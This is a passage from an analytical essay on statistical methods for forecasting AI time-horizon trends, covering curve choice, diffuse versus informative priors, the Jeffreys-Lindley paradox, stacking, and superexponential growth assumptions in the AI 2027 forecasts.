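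Ge and colleagues also built a fuller statistical model, in which the horizon is a system's basic ability multiplied by a boost from training in step-by-step reasoning. Each part follows its own sigmoid. They gave every parameter a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10, which they call "weakly informative". The estimated inflection points were 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. Every curve of this form eventually levels off, so the priors can affect when that happens but cannot prevent it.

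Their comparison of fits is weak evidence for a plateau. The mean squared error in the raw horizon was 204 for the version with sigmoids, 340 for METR's exponential and 2,875 for a version that replaces the sigmoids with exponentials. That last version becomes METR's exponential as its reasoning boost shrinks to zero, so it could have had an error of about 340. Its error was much larger because they fitted it to successes and failures on tasks and then scored it on raw horizons. They acknowledge that the different fitting criteria make the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

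The paper considers both the plateau and continued exponential growth plausible. It also proves that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, slows as it passes each inflection, and levels off after the last one. Progress then depends on whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrives, a question the paper leaves to people who know the field.

### A bend in early 2024

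A less drastic change is to let the straight line bend once. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, fits both a single line and two joined lines to the logarithms of frontier systems' horizons. The two joined lines did better on the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters. The date of the bend was less certain. When the fit was repeated with some points removed, the middle half of the estimated dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but the 5th percentile was the beginning of 2023.

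An undergraduate who extended Moss's analysis, using METR's public data and allowing for errors in the human times, also put the bend in early 2024. Stacking, a method that looks for the mixture of curves that best predicts held-out data, gave the bent line 64% of the weight. This is a slight reason to prefer the bent line, since the result comes from a forum comment whose author calls the two fits almost equally good. The choice still matters for forecasts, because using METR's faster growth rate since 2024 instead of the one since 2023 brings the one-month date forward by seven months.

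The cause of the bend is also unclear. Most estimates place it several months before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning system, o1-preview, so training in step-by-step reasoning may not explain it. The bend could also be an artefact of the task suite, which combines very short tasks with much longer ones from other sets. If the longer tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply, steady progress will appear to speed up once systems have mastered the short tasks. The bend falls near that point, but nobody has shown that combining the task sets caused it.

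### What to put on the vertical axis

Epoch's index rises in a roughly straight line, while METR's time horizons rise exponentially, though both track much the same progress. Both come from logistic curves, but METR measures ability by the logarithm of the horizon, so equal gains in ability multiply the horizon by the same factor. On METR's suite, a gain of about six percentage points in the overall success rate corresponds to one doubling of the horizon. A chart of METR's raw success rates looks much more like Epoch's chart than a steep exponential.

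This has led to the objection that no available vertical axis measures capability in equal steps. METR's corrected figures give Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 719 minutes. If every minute were an equal step in capability, a version upgrade within three months would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Claude Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone would accept. The index has a similar weakness because its equal steps depend on the assumed logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark scores equally well but space the systems differently.

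The objection is a good reason to avoid claims such as "AI became twice as capable this year", but it is weaker against forecasts. A curve passes 167 hours on the same date whether the chart shows hours or their logarithms. The choice of axis still affects which curve looks simple enough to extend and which errors count as equally large, as in the sigmoid fit. A one-month horizon is also defined in working time, which doesn't depend on any general notion of capability.

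The conversion from ability to hours can still be inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason for the roughly linear relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to continue beyond 30 hours. Difficulty could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply. Going from 30 hours to one working month takes 2.5 doublings, or about a year at the five-system rate. The one-month date would therefore come about a year earlier if difficulty were flat over that range, and about a year later if each doubling needed twice the usual gain in ability. A straight line in ability would fit the existing data equally well in both cases.

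### How a diffuse prior favours the straight line

A Bayesian can also compare shapes by calculating how probable the data are under each. Diffuse priors do little harm when a forecaster estimates a growth rate from enough data, but they can determine the result when the forecaster compares shapes.

Take the curvature term again and treat the noise level as known. Let *q̂* be the estimated curvature, *e* its standard error and *z* = *q̂*/*e*. Both shapes have an intercept and a slope, so flat priors on these cancel. If the trend is straight, *q̂* has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance *e*². If it is curved, let *q* have a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation *τ*. The estimate then varies with both *q* and the noise, so its variance is *e*² + *τ*². Dividing the first density by the second at the observed value gives the *Bayes factor* in favour of the straight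 line:

BF = √(1 + *τ*²/*e*²) × exp[−(*z*²/2) × *τ*²/(*τ*² + *e*²)]

Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the posterior odds. As *τ* increases, the exponential never falls below exp(−*z*²/2), but the square root grows without limit. A wide enough prior can therefore bring the posterior probability of the straight line arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the data are.

Suppose that results from more AI systems put the curvature at 0.30, with a standard error of 0.10. The two-sided p-value is 0.003, so a classical test rejects the straight line. The Bayesian answer depends on the width of the prior:

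| Prior standard deviation of *q* | 95% credible interval for *q* if the trend is curved | Bayes factor | Probability of a straight line, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08–0.46 | 18 to 1 for the curve | 5% |
| 1 | 0.10–0.49 | 9 to 1 for the curve | 10% |
| 10 | 0.10–0.50 | 1.1 to 1 for the line | 53% |
| 100 | 0.10–0.50 | 11 to 1 for the line | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.10–0.50 | 111 to 1 for the line | 99% |

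The equivalence between trend lines and flat-prior estimates does not extend to choosing the shape of the trend. Widening the prior on the curvature hardly changes the curvature estimate, but it raises the odds for a straight line. With the five actual horizons and a noise level of 0.35 doublings, those odds are 1.2 to 1, 24 to 1 and 240 to 1 for prior standard deviations of 0.3, 10 and 100. A classical statistician and a Bayesian with a very diffuse prior therefore agree on how large the curvature would be but disagree on whether there is any.

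A wide prior puts most of its weight on implausible curves. With a standard deviation of 10, the growth rate has an even chance of changing by more than 13 doublings a year within a single year, and very little weight is left for curvatures near 0.30. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) explains that as the prior's variance grows, the region where the likelihood isn't negligible loses all its weight, leaving only the information that the simpler hypothesis could be true.

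M. S. Bartlett described this effect in 1957, in a comment on a paper by Dennis Lindley. According to *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025), the effect is a paradox only for people who believe that a diffuse prior adequately represents a lack of knowledge. Recognizing that no trend is exactly straight doesn't help much, because, as *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes, spreading the prior weight on zero over a small interval makes no material difference.

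In Lindley's version, the prior stays fixed and the amount of data grows while *z* stays the same. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) shows that the two versions are mathematically equivalent. This also follows from the formula, because only the ratio *τ*/*e* matters. But *z* would not normally stay the same as the data grows, and *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) argues that a true conflict of this kind becomes vanishingly rare in large samples. If the curvature really is 0.30, four times as much data would halve the standard error and raise *z* to about 6. Even the prior with a standard deviation of 10 would then give odds of more than 300,000 to 1 for the curve. Forecasters with a few dozen AI systems can't count on getting that much data.

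The same paper also explains the effect in frequentist terms, as a test that becomes stricter as the prior widens. In the example, a Bayesian who starts from even odds and a prior standard deviation of 1 prefers the curve when the estimate is at least 2.2 standard errors from zero. That happens in 3% of samples from a truly straight trend. With a prior standard deviation of 100, the estimate has to be at least 3.7 standard errors from zero, which happens in 0.02% of them.

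A completely flat prior on the curvature is worse still. A flat density stays flat when multiplied by any positive constant. This constant cancels when estimating *q* but not in the Bayes factor, so the odds between the shapes can be any positive number. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* endorses a ban on such priors for choosing between nested models, where one model is a special case of the other.

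The preference for a straight line also depends on the vertical axis. A very diffuse prior on curvature favours exponential growth if *y* is the logarithm of the horizon, but favours adding the same number of hours every year if *y* is the horizon in hours. A forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing *τ* from growth rates that seem possible, which makes the prior informative. Forecasters who expect growth to accelerate, for instance because AI systems speed up AI research, can centre the prior above zero.

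### Comparing and combining curves

Cross-validation avoids a prior on the shape by hiding part of the data and predicting it from the rest. The choice of what to hide determines what is tested. Nguyen and Fithian hid families of tasks, which suits their aim of measuring horizons but does not test a forecast of later systems. For a trend, the natural choice is to hide the latest systems. When Claude Opus 4.5 is hidden, the straight line through the other four horizons predicts 294 minutes for it, and the quadratic curve predicts 548. METR measured 320. The straight line was much closer, but this was one prediction three and a half months ahead. A forecaster who uses this result to predict a date in 2028 has to assume that the curve that works over a few months will also work over years.

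Information criteria use all the data and penalize each extra parameter. In the five-system example, the curvature term improves the fit by 1.82 points. The penalty for the term is 2 points under the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the logarithm of the number of observations, here 1.61, under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). AIC therefore prefers the straight line and BIC prefers the curve, each by about 0.2 points, which is practically a tie. BIC also implicitly assumes a prior, since it approximates a Bayes factor whose prior on the extra parameter carries about as much information as one observation.

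One commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* found BIC arbitrary and suggested starting from subjective odds, such as 4 to 1 in favor of a single line, and updating them with Bayes factors. This makes the odds between the shapes explicit, but it still requires choosing the width of the prior on the change in slope.

A curve that fits past data well may still not describe future progress. *Think Fast* (2026) measures the horizons of AI systems that have to answer without writing out their reasoning. An exponential had an *R*² of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date, and 0.46 for linear growth. *Think Fast* chose the exponential partly because the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity changed greatly when the data were resampled, and partly because a doubling time is easy to report. This instability is a good reason to distrust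 any date from the hyperbola. But progress could still follow a curve that is hard to estimate, and the difference in fit is too small to rule out a hyperbola.

Bayesian model averaging keeps all the curves and weights each one's forecast by its posterior probability. It treats uncertainty about shape like uncertainty about a slope, but it assumes that one of the candidates is true and stays true over the forecast period. Because the weights depend on Bayes factors, diffuse priors on extra parameters push the average towards the simplest curve. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call the method flawed when none of the candidates is the true process. This almost certainly applies to AI progress, where the candidates are simple formulas chosen for convenience.

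They recommend stacking instead, which chooses non-negative weights *w*ₖ that add up to one and maximise

Σᵢ log Σₖ *w*ₖ *p*ₖ(*y*ᵢ | all data except *y*ᵢ)

where *p*ₖ is curve *k*'s predictive density for a held-out point. The weights reward a mixture that predicts well and aren't probabilities that a curve is true, so the bent line's 64% does not mean that it is probably right. The Lindley–Bartlett effect is also absent. Once a prior is diffuse enough to leave the predictions unchanged, widening it further leaves the weights unchanged too.

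*A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives stacking a Bayesian justification for large samples when a true model exists but is not among the candidates. The justification fails if nobody can specify a true model, though statisticians have used stacking successfully in such cases.

Stacking still assumes that the future resembles the held-out points, which all come from the past. This is a serious limitation for Moss's curves because their predictions for the past are so similar that very different weights would give nearly the same score. But raising the quadratic curve's weight from 30% to 70%, with the rest on the linear curve, would make the average date for the 125-year horizon about a year earlier.

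The simplest remedy is a sensitivity analysis that reports the forecast under every curve, as Moss's table does. It doesn't require weighting the curves, but it assumes that at least one of them is close to what will happen. METR warned in March 2026 that its horizon estimates were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as AI systems approached the limits of its task suite, so such tables are likely to become more useful.

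Readers who want a single date still have to choose how to weight the curves. With equal weights on Moss's linear, quadratic and power-law curves, the median date for a one-month horizon is roughly March 2028. Adding the saturating curve with equal weight moves the median to about June 2028 and leaves almost a 25% chance that the horizon never reaches one month, so a 90% interval for the date would have no upper limit. All four curves fit the results up to the end of 2025 about equally well, so the weight on the saturating curve has to be based on other evidence about whether progress will stall.

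## Forecasts that use informative priors

Forecasters can also express evidence from outside the trend line as a prior. In the extreme case, they use no trend line. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated when AGI would arrive from how long researchers had been trying to build it, how much effort and computing power they had used, and their lack of success so far. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at the same cost or less.

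### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson starts with the rule Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown probability *p* of producing AGI, and give *p* a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so after *n* failures the posterior density of *p* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of success in the next year is the average of *p* over this posterior:

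∫₀¹ *p* (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success by counting one imaginary success and one imaginary failure along with the real results. After *n* years of failure, multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* years all fail too. AI research is conventionally dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes 64 years of failure by 2020. The chance of 16 more is 65/81, so the rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

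The same rule gives absurd answers for 1956. With no failures yet, the chance of AGI is 50% in the first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. The ten-year chance also depends on the length of a trial, rising to 99% with one-month trials and falling to 83% with two-year trials. As with the flat priors on growth rates and doubling times, a prior that seems neutral about one quantity implies a strong assumption about another.

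### First-trial probability and virtual successes

Davidson keeps the repeated trials but replaces the uniform prior with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. He describes it by two numbers. The *first-trial probability*, 1/*N*, is the chance of success before any failures. The number of *virtual successes*, *v*, controls how quickly failures lower that chance. After *n* failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

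1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) shows the effect of *v* using a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the next trial's chance of success is 1/200 with one virtual success but 1/110 with ten, because more virtual successes represent a firmer initial opinion. Davidson mostly uses one virtual success, which gives a 50% chance of AGI within the first *N* − 1 trials.

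He chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with other projects. In his made-up example, if hard problems in computer science had a 25% chance of being solved within 20 years, the first-trial probability would be 1/61. His actual comparisons included technologies that a scientific field was seriously trying to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. From these he arrived at a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He considered all of these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

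With the central value, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/379, or 4%. The 64 failures lower this semi-informative forecast only from 5% (16/315) to 4%, so it depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lower the forecast from 94% to 20%.

Besides treating each year as a trial, Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. He expected both to grow quickly, which would fit more trials into the years before 2036, so his central estimates rose to 8% for researcher-years and 15% for computing power. He gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. This gave a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, and plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

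That 8% is now out of date. Davidson left out how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving, so that others could add this evidence. He thought leaving it out made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were far from AGI. After five years of rapid progress, it probably makes them too low. But the prior is hard to update on time horizons, because that requires knowing how probable the observed horizons would be for each possible date of AGI. A prior on the growth rate is much easier to combine with a trend.

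### Adding a prior to the five-system trend

The five AI systems gave a slope of 2.42 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.164. Suppose a forecaster had expected the older trend of one doubling every 207 days, or 1.76 a year, to continue, and expressed this as a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the estimate from the data is also treated as normal, the posterior mean is an average weighted by one over each variance:

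(2.42/0.164² + 1.76/0.2²) / (1/0.164² + 1/0.2²) = 2.16

The data get about 60% of the weight and the prior 40%. The doubling time is 169 days (95% credible interval 152 to 191), compared with 151 days (124 to 193) under the flat prior. The median date for a one-month horizon moves from late December 2027 to early May 2028.

The normal approximation treats the noise level as known, which is a poor assumption with five points. Multiplying the prior by the exact *t*-shaped likelihood, with flat priors on the intercept and log *σ*, gives a median of 2.01 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 182 days. The interval is roughly 155 to 231 days, and the one-month date moves to early August 2028. The prior has more influence here because the calculation allows for higher noise levels, which reduce the weight of the data. The heavy tails of the *t* distribution only widened the interval under a flat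 prior, but they also move its centre when an informative prior disagrees with the data.

The prior and the estimate differ by 0.66 doublings a year, about 2.5 times the standard deviation expected for that difference if both described the same growth rate. Averaging them makes sense if the newer systems did unusually well by chance. But if growth sped up in early 2024, the rate of 1.76 doublings a year is accurate only for the period before then, and the average describes neither period.

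A standard deviation of 0.2 is too narrow for a forecaster who allows for changes in the rate after early 2025. It is close to the uncertainty in Kwa and colleagues' estimate, whose interval of 166 to 240 days corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.17, but that interval covers only uncertainty about the average rate from 2019 to early 2025. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the normal approximation gives 155 days, almost the same as the flat-prior result.

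### Counting the same systems twice

A more basic fault in this update is that it counts GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, once in the prior, because the older trend already includes them, and once in the likelihood.

Double counting makes a forecaster too confident. In the extreme case, someone could take the five-system estimate as a prior and update it on the same five systems. The estimate would stay at 2.42, but its standard error would shrink from 0.164 to 0.116 without any new information.

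Leaving out the two repeated systems almost eliminates the update. The three later systems, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, came out within eight months of each other. If the noise level is 0.35 doublings, their slope of 2.30 has a standard error of 0.81. Combining that slope with the prior shortens the doubling time only from 207 days to 203. This calculation uses only the slope among the three new points. A full update would also use the height of the old trend line, and new systems well above that line would count as evidence of faster growth.

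Double counting is harder to detect when the prior comes from judgement. If forecasters have seen METR's chart, their intuition that progress is accelerating is probably based partly on the same data. They can reduce the problem by writing down their priors before looking at new results, or by basing them on a different kind of evidence.

### Priors on acceleration

The dispute over superexponential growth turns on evidence of a different kind. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, together with a statistical model of when AI systems would become superhuman coders. It assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes *d* times as much progress as the one before. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, then *n* doublings take

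*T*(1 + *d* + *d*² + … + *d*^(*n*−1)) = *T*(1 − *d*^*n*)/(1 − *d*)

When *d* is 1, growth is exponential and the total is *nT*. When *d* is below 1, the total never exceeds *T*/(1 − *d*), so the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. The group measures progress by effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The formula also holds in calendar time if effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate.

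The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and a first doubling time of 131 days. It illustrates *d* and is not the group's forecast, which also includes AI systems speeding up research.

| *d* | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | November 2027 | January 2034 | Never |
| 1 | September 2027 | June 2031 | Never |
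| 0.92 | June 2027 | February 2029 | May 2030 |
| 0.90 | May 2027 | October 2028 | June 2029 |

Reducing *d* from 1 to 0.92 brings the one-month horizon forward by three months and the 125-year horizon by 28 months. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports a larger effect in the group's full statistical model, where raising *d* from 0.92 to 1, with the other settings at their defaults, moves the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. A METR note finds that changing *d* alone can put the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and adds that there is little data on this parameter.

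In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton argues that a superexponential fit to METR's measurements deserves no more than about 5% of the weight. He accepts that the trend had recently become steeper, but he thinks the cause is temporary. The newest systems came from reinforcement learning on reasoning, which developers had only begun to scale up. Spending on a new method can grow very fast from a low base, but that growth has to slow once spending approaches the level of older methods. He instead proposes an exponential with wide error bars, fitted to the past year for a forecast one year ahead and to the past five years for a forecast five years ahead.

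Hilton also gives a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. If a task takes twice as long, training on it gives feedback half as often, so doubling the horizon should take roughly twice the compute. Exponential growth in compute would then produce exponential growth in horizons. He still expects superexponential growth eventually, once AI systems substantially speed up AI research. His 5% is about whether the existing measurements justify extrapolating an acceleration.

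*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) mostly agrees with the critique about the measurements. It says that the recent speed-up isn't strong evidence and that AI Futures relies more on conceptual arguments. AI Futures originally gave superexponential growth a 45% weight and now thinks the weight should have been higher. This is consistent with Moss's finding that curves that fit past data similarly can produce very different forecasts.

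One of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth relies on the horizon being defined in human working time. A superintelligent AI would be better than people at coding tasks of every length, so its success rate might never fall below the required level, which would make its horizon infinite. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then.

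Hilton replied that an infinite horizon assumes perfect reliability. A system that succeeds on 99% of million-year tasks must do worse on ten-million-year tasks, even if each longer task is just ten of the shorter ones in a row. In that simple case, it would succeed on about 90% of the longer tasks, and its 50% horizon would be finite, at about 69 million years. An AI Futures author answered that this was his main reason for doubting an infinite horizon, though he still found it odd that a superintelligence would almost always fail at tasks of some length.

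Even if the horizon does become infinite, we can infer little from that about its growth between a few hours and a few months. It could grow almost exponentially until shortly before it becomes infinite. AI Futures considers this conceivable but expects the acceleration to appear earlier.

They also argue that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts, and noticing mistakes. These skills apply to many kinds of work, so a system that has them for a project of one length may need little more for a project twice as long. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* finds a similar argument plausible, because a system that could do weeks of real work might need only slight changes to do years of it. Hilton doubts that such all-purpose skills exist, since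 combining ten intricate million-year projects into one ten-million-year project could be a hard problem of its own.

Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures authors, tried to check his intuitions by estimating how hard successive doublings would be without seeing what his answers implied for the formula. He expected substantial acceleration to begin at horizons of weeks to months. His answers implied that a constant *d* below 1 makes growth accelerate too much at short horizons relative to long ones, but the authors kept a constant *d*, with a median of 0.92, because they found no better formula that was similarly simple. They rejected a value of 0.7 partly because it fitted past horizons badly, so the prior already reflects some of the data.

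Lifland's estimates support a prior in which growth is close to exponential up to a time horizon of about a month and faster than exponential beyond it. Such a prior would barely change the forecast date for a one-month horizon, but could bring the date for a 125-year horizon forward by years. It also puts Hilton and AI Futures closer together than their percentages suggest, because Hilton's 5% applies to an acceleration extrapolated from existing data, while the AI Futures figure applies to the growth AI Futures expects.

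Hilton has since found possible evidence against his own view. In a 2026 post, he quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who estimated that the mathematics problems AI systems could solve had been getting ten times longer each year (doubling every 110 days), from about five seconds for grade-school problems to about 100 minutes for Olympiad problems. Based on this trend, Brown had expected a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions, in perhaps 2028, and he says it came much sooner.

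Hilton writes that the break would be substantial evidence against his argument if careful measurement confirmed it. But a single solved problem isn't enough to estimate a 50% horizon, and developers announce their successes rather than all the problems they tried. A commenter also found no clear acceleration in Epoch's mathematics index. Hilton replied that the index could rise steadily even if horizons in human time grew superexponentially, because different things are difficult for AI systems and for people.

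### titotal's criticism and the reply

In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* statistical model. Besides objecting to the weight the model gives to superexponential growth, titotal pointed out that the time until the horizon becomes infinite, *T*/(1 − *d*), doesn't depend on the current horizon, so it would be the same starting from 15 nanoseconds as from 15 minutes.

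AI Futures replies that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. It links the difficulty of a doubling to what AI systems can already do, so a system with a much shorter horizon should have a much longer doubling time. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If *d* is 0.9 and the doubling time is five months at 15 minutes, the doubling time would have been about 18 years at 15 nanoseconds.

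This answers the objection logically, but it shows how much the formula depends on assumptions. The date of the infinite horizon depends on *T*, which forecasters can estimate from data, and on *d*, which the authors chose partly by intuition. When *d* is near 1, small changes in it have large effects because the uncertain quantity is in the denominator, as it is when a crossing date is computed from a slope near zero. Raising *d* from 0.92 to 0.96 doubles the wait.

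titotal also ran the statistical model backwards and found that it matched past horizons and past research speeds poorly. The authors attributed this largely to a bug in how their code calculated the effect of AI systems on research speed. Fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. With all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with a few smaller ones of their own, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. (They paid each critic $500.)

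The forecasters defend publishing a flawed statistical model on the grounds that people have to make decisions about AI anyway and would otherwise rely on intuition alone. This is a good argument for explicit priors, since titotal could find the mistakes only because the assumptions were in public code. It doesn't justify trusting any particular value of *d*, and the median moved by more than two years, which shows that the original dates were less certain than they looked.

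### Priors on how long a trend will last

Other forecasters put a prior on how long the trend will continue. Scott Alexander does this in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that exponential growth has to level off eventually, but objects to forecasters who assume it is about to. His examples include official forecasts that repeatedly showed solar installations leveling off, and the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's horizons.

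For a process that nobody understands, Alexander's default is Lindy's law, the rule that a process will last about as long again as it already has. Suppose an observer comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend has lasted *t* years, the probability that it lasts at least *r* more is

*t*/(*t* + *r*)

The median remaining time is therefore *t*. Alexander dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, so his default is that the trend lasts another seven years. The probability that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. He calls seven years the average, but under this formula it is the median, and the average is infinite.

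A Bayesian gets the same formula from a prior that is flat in the logarithm of the trend's total lifespan. Laplace's rule also reduces to this formula when the trials are very short and the event being forecast is the end of the trend instead of the arrival of AGI. Davidson's objection to that rule therefore applies here too, because the prior ignores what is known about similar cases. A sample of technological trends chosen without regard to how long they lasted would give a better estimate. Alexander's cases of premature pessimism are not such a sample, though he also mentions airspeed records, which did level off.

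The formula's result also depends on when the trend began, and Lindy's law doesn't specify how to choose that date. On Moss's straight line, the horizon reaches one month in September 2028, about 2.3 years after Alexander's essay. If the trend began in 2019, the formula gives it a 75% chance of lasting until then. But Alexander measures from the last time a trend changed shape, and several analyses date a bend in METR's trend to early 2024. Counting from the bend lowers the chance to about 50%.

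Another objection is that Lindy's law suits things without a natural limit to their lifespan, such as books. AI progress has depended on rapidly growing spending on chips and data centres, which can't outgrow the economy for long. The law also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful because people tend to write about a trend when it has become striking. Alexander would agree with part of this, because he prefers forecasts based on an understanding of the process and offers Lindy's law only to people who claim to have none. The law is useful against a confident claim that progress will stop this year, but it is a weak basis for a forecast's probabilities because most forecasters know more than it assumes.

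A prior on persistence also has to include what happens after the trend ends. After a break halfway to the threshold, the milestone would come later if growth returned to one doubling every 207 days, and never if growth stopped. Alexander's 22% covers both cases.

### Priors on the threshold

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. A factor of three is 1.58 doublings, so with a doubling time of 131 days, the change brings the milestone forward by about seven months. If growth is superexponential with *d* = 0.92, as in the table, the change brings it forward by only a little over three months, because the later doublings are faster. The priors on the threshold and on acceleration therefore can't be assessed separately.

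Forecasters have differed by much more than a factor of three. For the original *AI 2027* forecast, Lifland chose a threshold of ten years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks. These thresholds differ by a factor of 80, or more than two years at the 131-day rate.

METR's measurements can't resolve this disagreement. According to METR's note on the metric's limitations, there is no right answer to whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or do the whole job alone, because METR has no tasks that involve repeated interaction with a person. All its tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration.

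Better evidence would come from inside software companies, such as how much engineers' work speeds up as horizons grow. A threshold of several years would look too high if systems with horizons of a few days already did most of a team's programming with little supervision, and too low if systems with horizons of months still needed constant correction. Forecasters make their prior testable by saying in advance which observations would change the threshold. Otherwise, they can easily lower it whenever AI systems seem impressive and raise it whenever the milestone is late.

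### When the prior determines the forecast

Some informative priors clearly add knowledge. The rate at which horizons grew before 2023 is relevant to growth afterwards, provided that the forecaster doesn't count the same systems twice and allows for the rate to change. Records of how long ambitious technologies took to develop are relevant to AGI, even if Davidson is right that the comparisons are weak. Both kinds of evidence existed before the forecast, and other people can check them.

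By contrast, the available data hardly change the weight on superexponential growth. If the only two possibilities are the table's curves for *d* = 1 and *d* = 0.92, the chance of a 125-year horizon before 2030 equals the weight on the second curve, so it is 5% or 45% depending on which of those weights the forecaster chooses. The conceptual arguments may still be good reasons for choosing one weight over another, but a reader who doubts them has no reason to accept the resulting date, however many horizons went into the calculation.

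Sometimes the forecast date helps to set the prior. Davidson says he sometimes adjusted his inputs according to which probabilities of AGI seemed reasonable. This can catch an absurd input, such as the 50% first-trial probability in Laplace's rule. But the output then partly reflects his opinion about AGI dates, so it can't independently support that opinion. Lifland's method of estimating the difficulty of doublings without seeing the implied date is a better safeguard, although his forecast still used a formula that didn't fit the estimates.

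## Whether more benchmark data brings the two approaches together

The prior based on the 2019–2025 trend had about 40% of the weight in the five-system estimate of the growth rate. Bayesians often answer complaints about priors by saying that enough data will outweigh the prior. A theorem supports this under certain conditions, which AI benchmark data meet for some forecasts but not others.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

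Forecasters who start with different priors reach nearly the same posterior if they see enough of the same data and none of them ruled out the truth in advance. That posterior is approximately normal, centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a standard deviation equal to the frequentist standard error. A 95% credible interval is therefore also an approximate 95% confidence interval.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, give the exact statement for *n* independent observations from one distribution with true parameter *θ*₀. If *θ̂* is the maximum-likelihood estimate and *i* is the Fisher information in one observation, then

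sup over *B* of | P(*θ* ∈ *B* | data) − N(*θ̂*, 1/(*n i*))(*B*) | → 0

The supremum is the largest gap between the probabilities that the posterior and the normal distribution give to any set *B*. It shrinks to zero in probability as *n* grows, under these conditions:

- The number of parameters stays fixed while the data grow.
- One setting of the parameters generates the data, and enough data can tell it apart from every other setting.
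- The likelihood is smooth, so that its logarithm is close to a parabola near the true value.
- The prior density is continuous and positive around the true value.

The prior loses its influence because the log posterior is the log prior plus *n* log-likelihood terms and a constant. As *n* grows, the sum of the likelihood terms grows, while the log prior stays the same size.

The last condition is easy to break. A forecaster who is certain that horizons can't double faster than every six months puts no prior weight on slopes above 2 doublings a year. If the true slope is 2.42, more data only concentrate the posterior just below 2.

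Trend lines require a more general version of the theorem, because systems released on different dates don't have identically distributed horizons. The information about the slope is *S*/*σ*², where *S* is again the sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average. This information has to grow without limit for the theorem to apply. If a thousand systems were all released on one day, *S* would be zero and the data would not change the prior on the growth rate.

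### Ten systems instead of five

Suppose METR measures five more systems, released at six-month intervals from three to five years after GPT-4, and they scatter around the same line as the first five. *S* rises from 4.51 to 18.8, and the slope's standard error falls from 0.164 to 0.080. The prior, with its standard deviation of 0.2, now has a weight of

(1/0.2²) / (1/0.2² + 1/0.080²) = 14%

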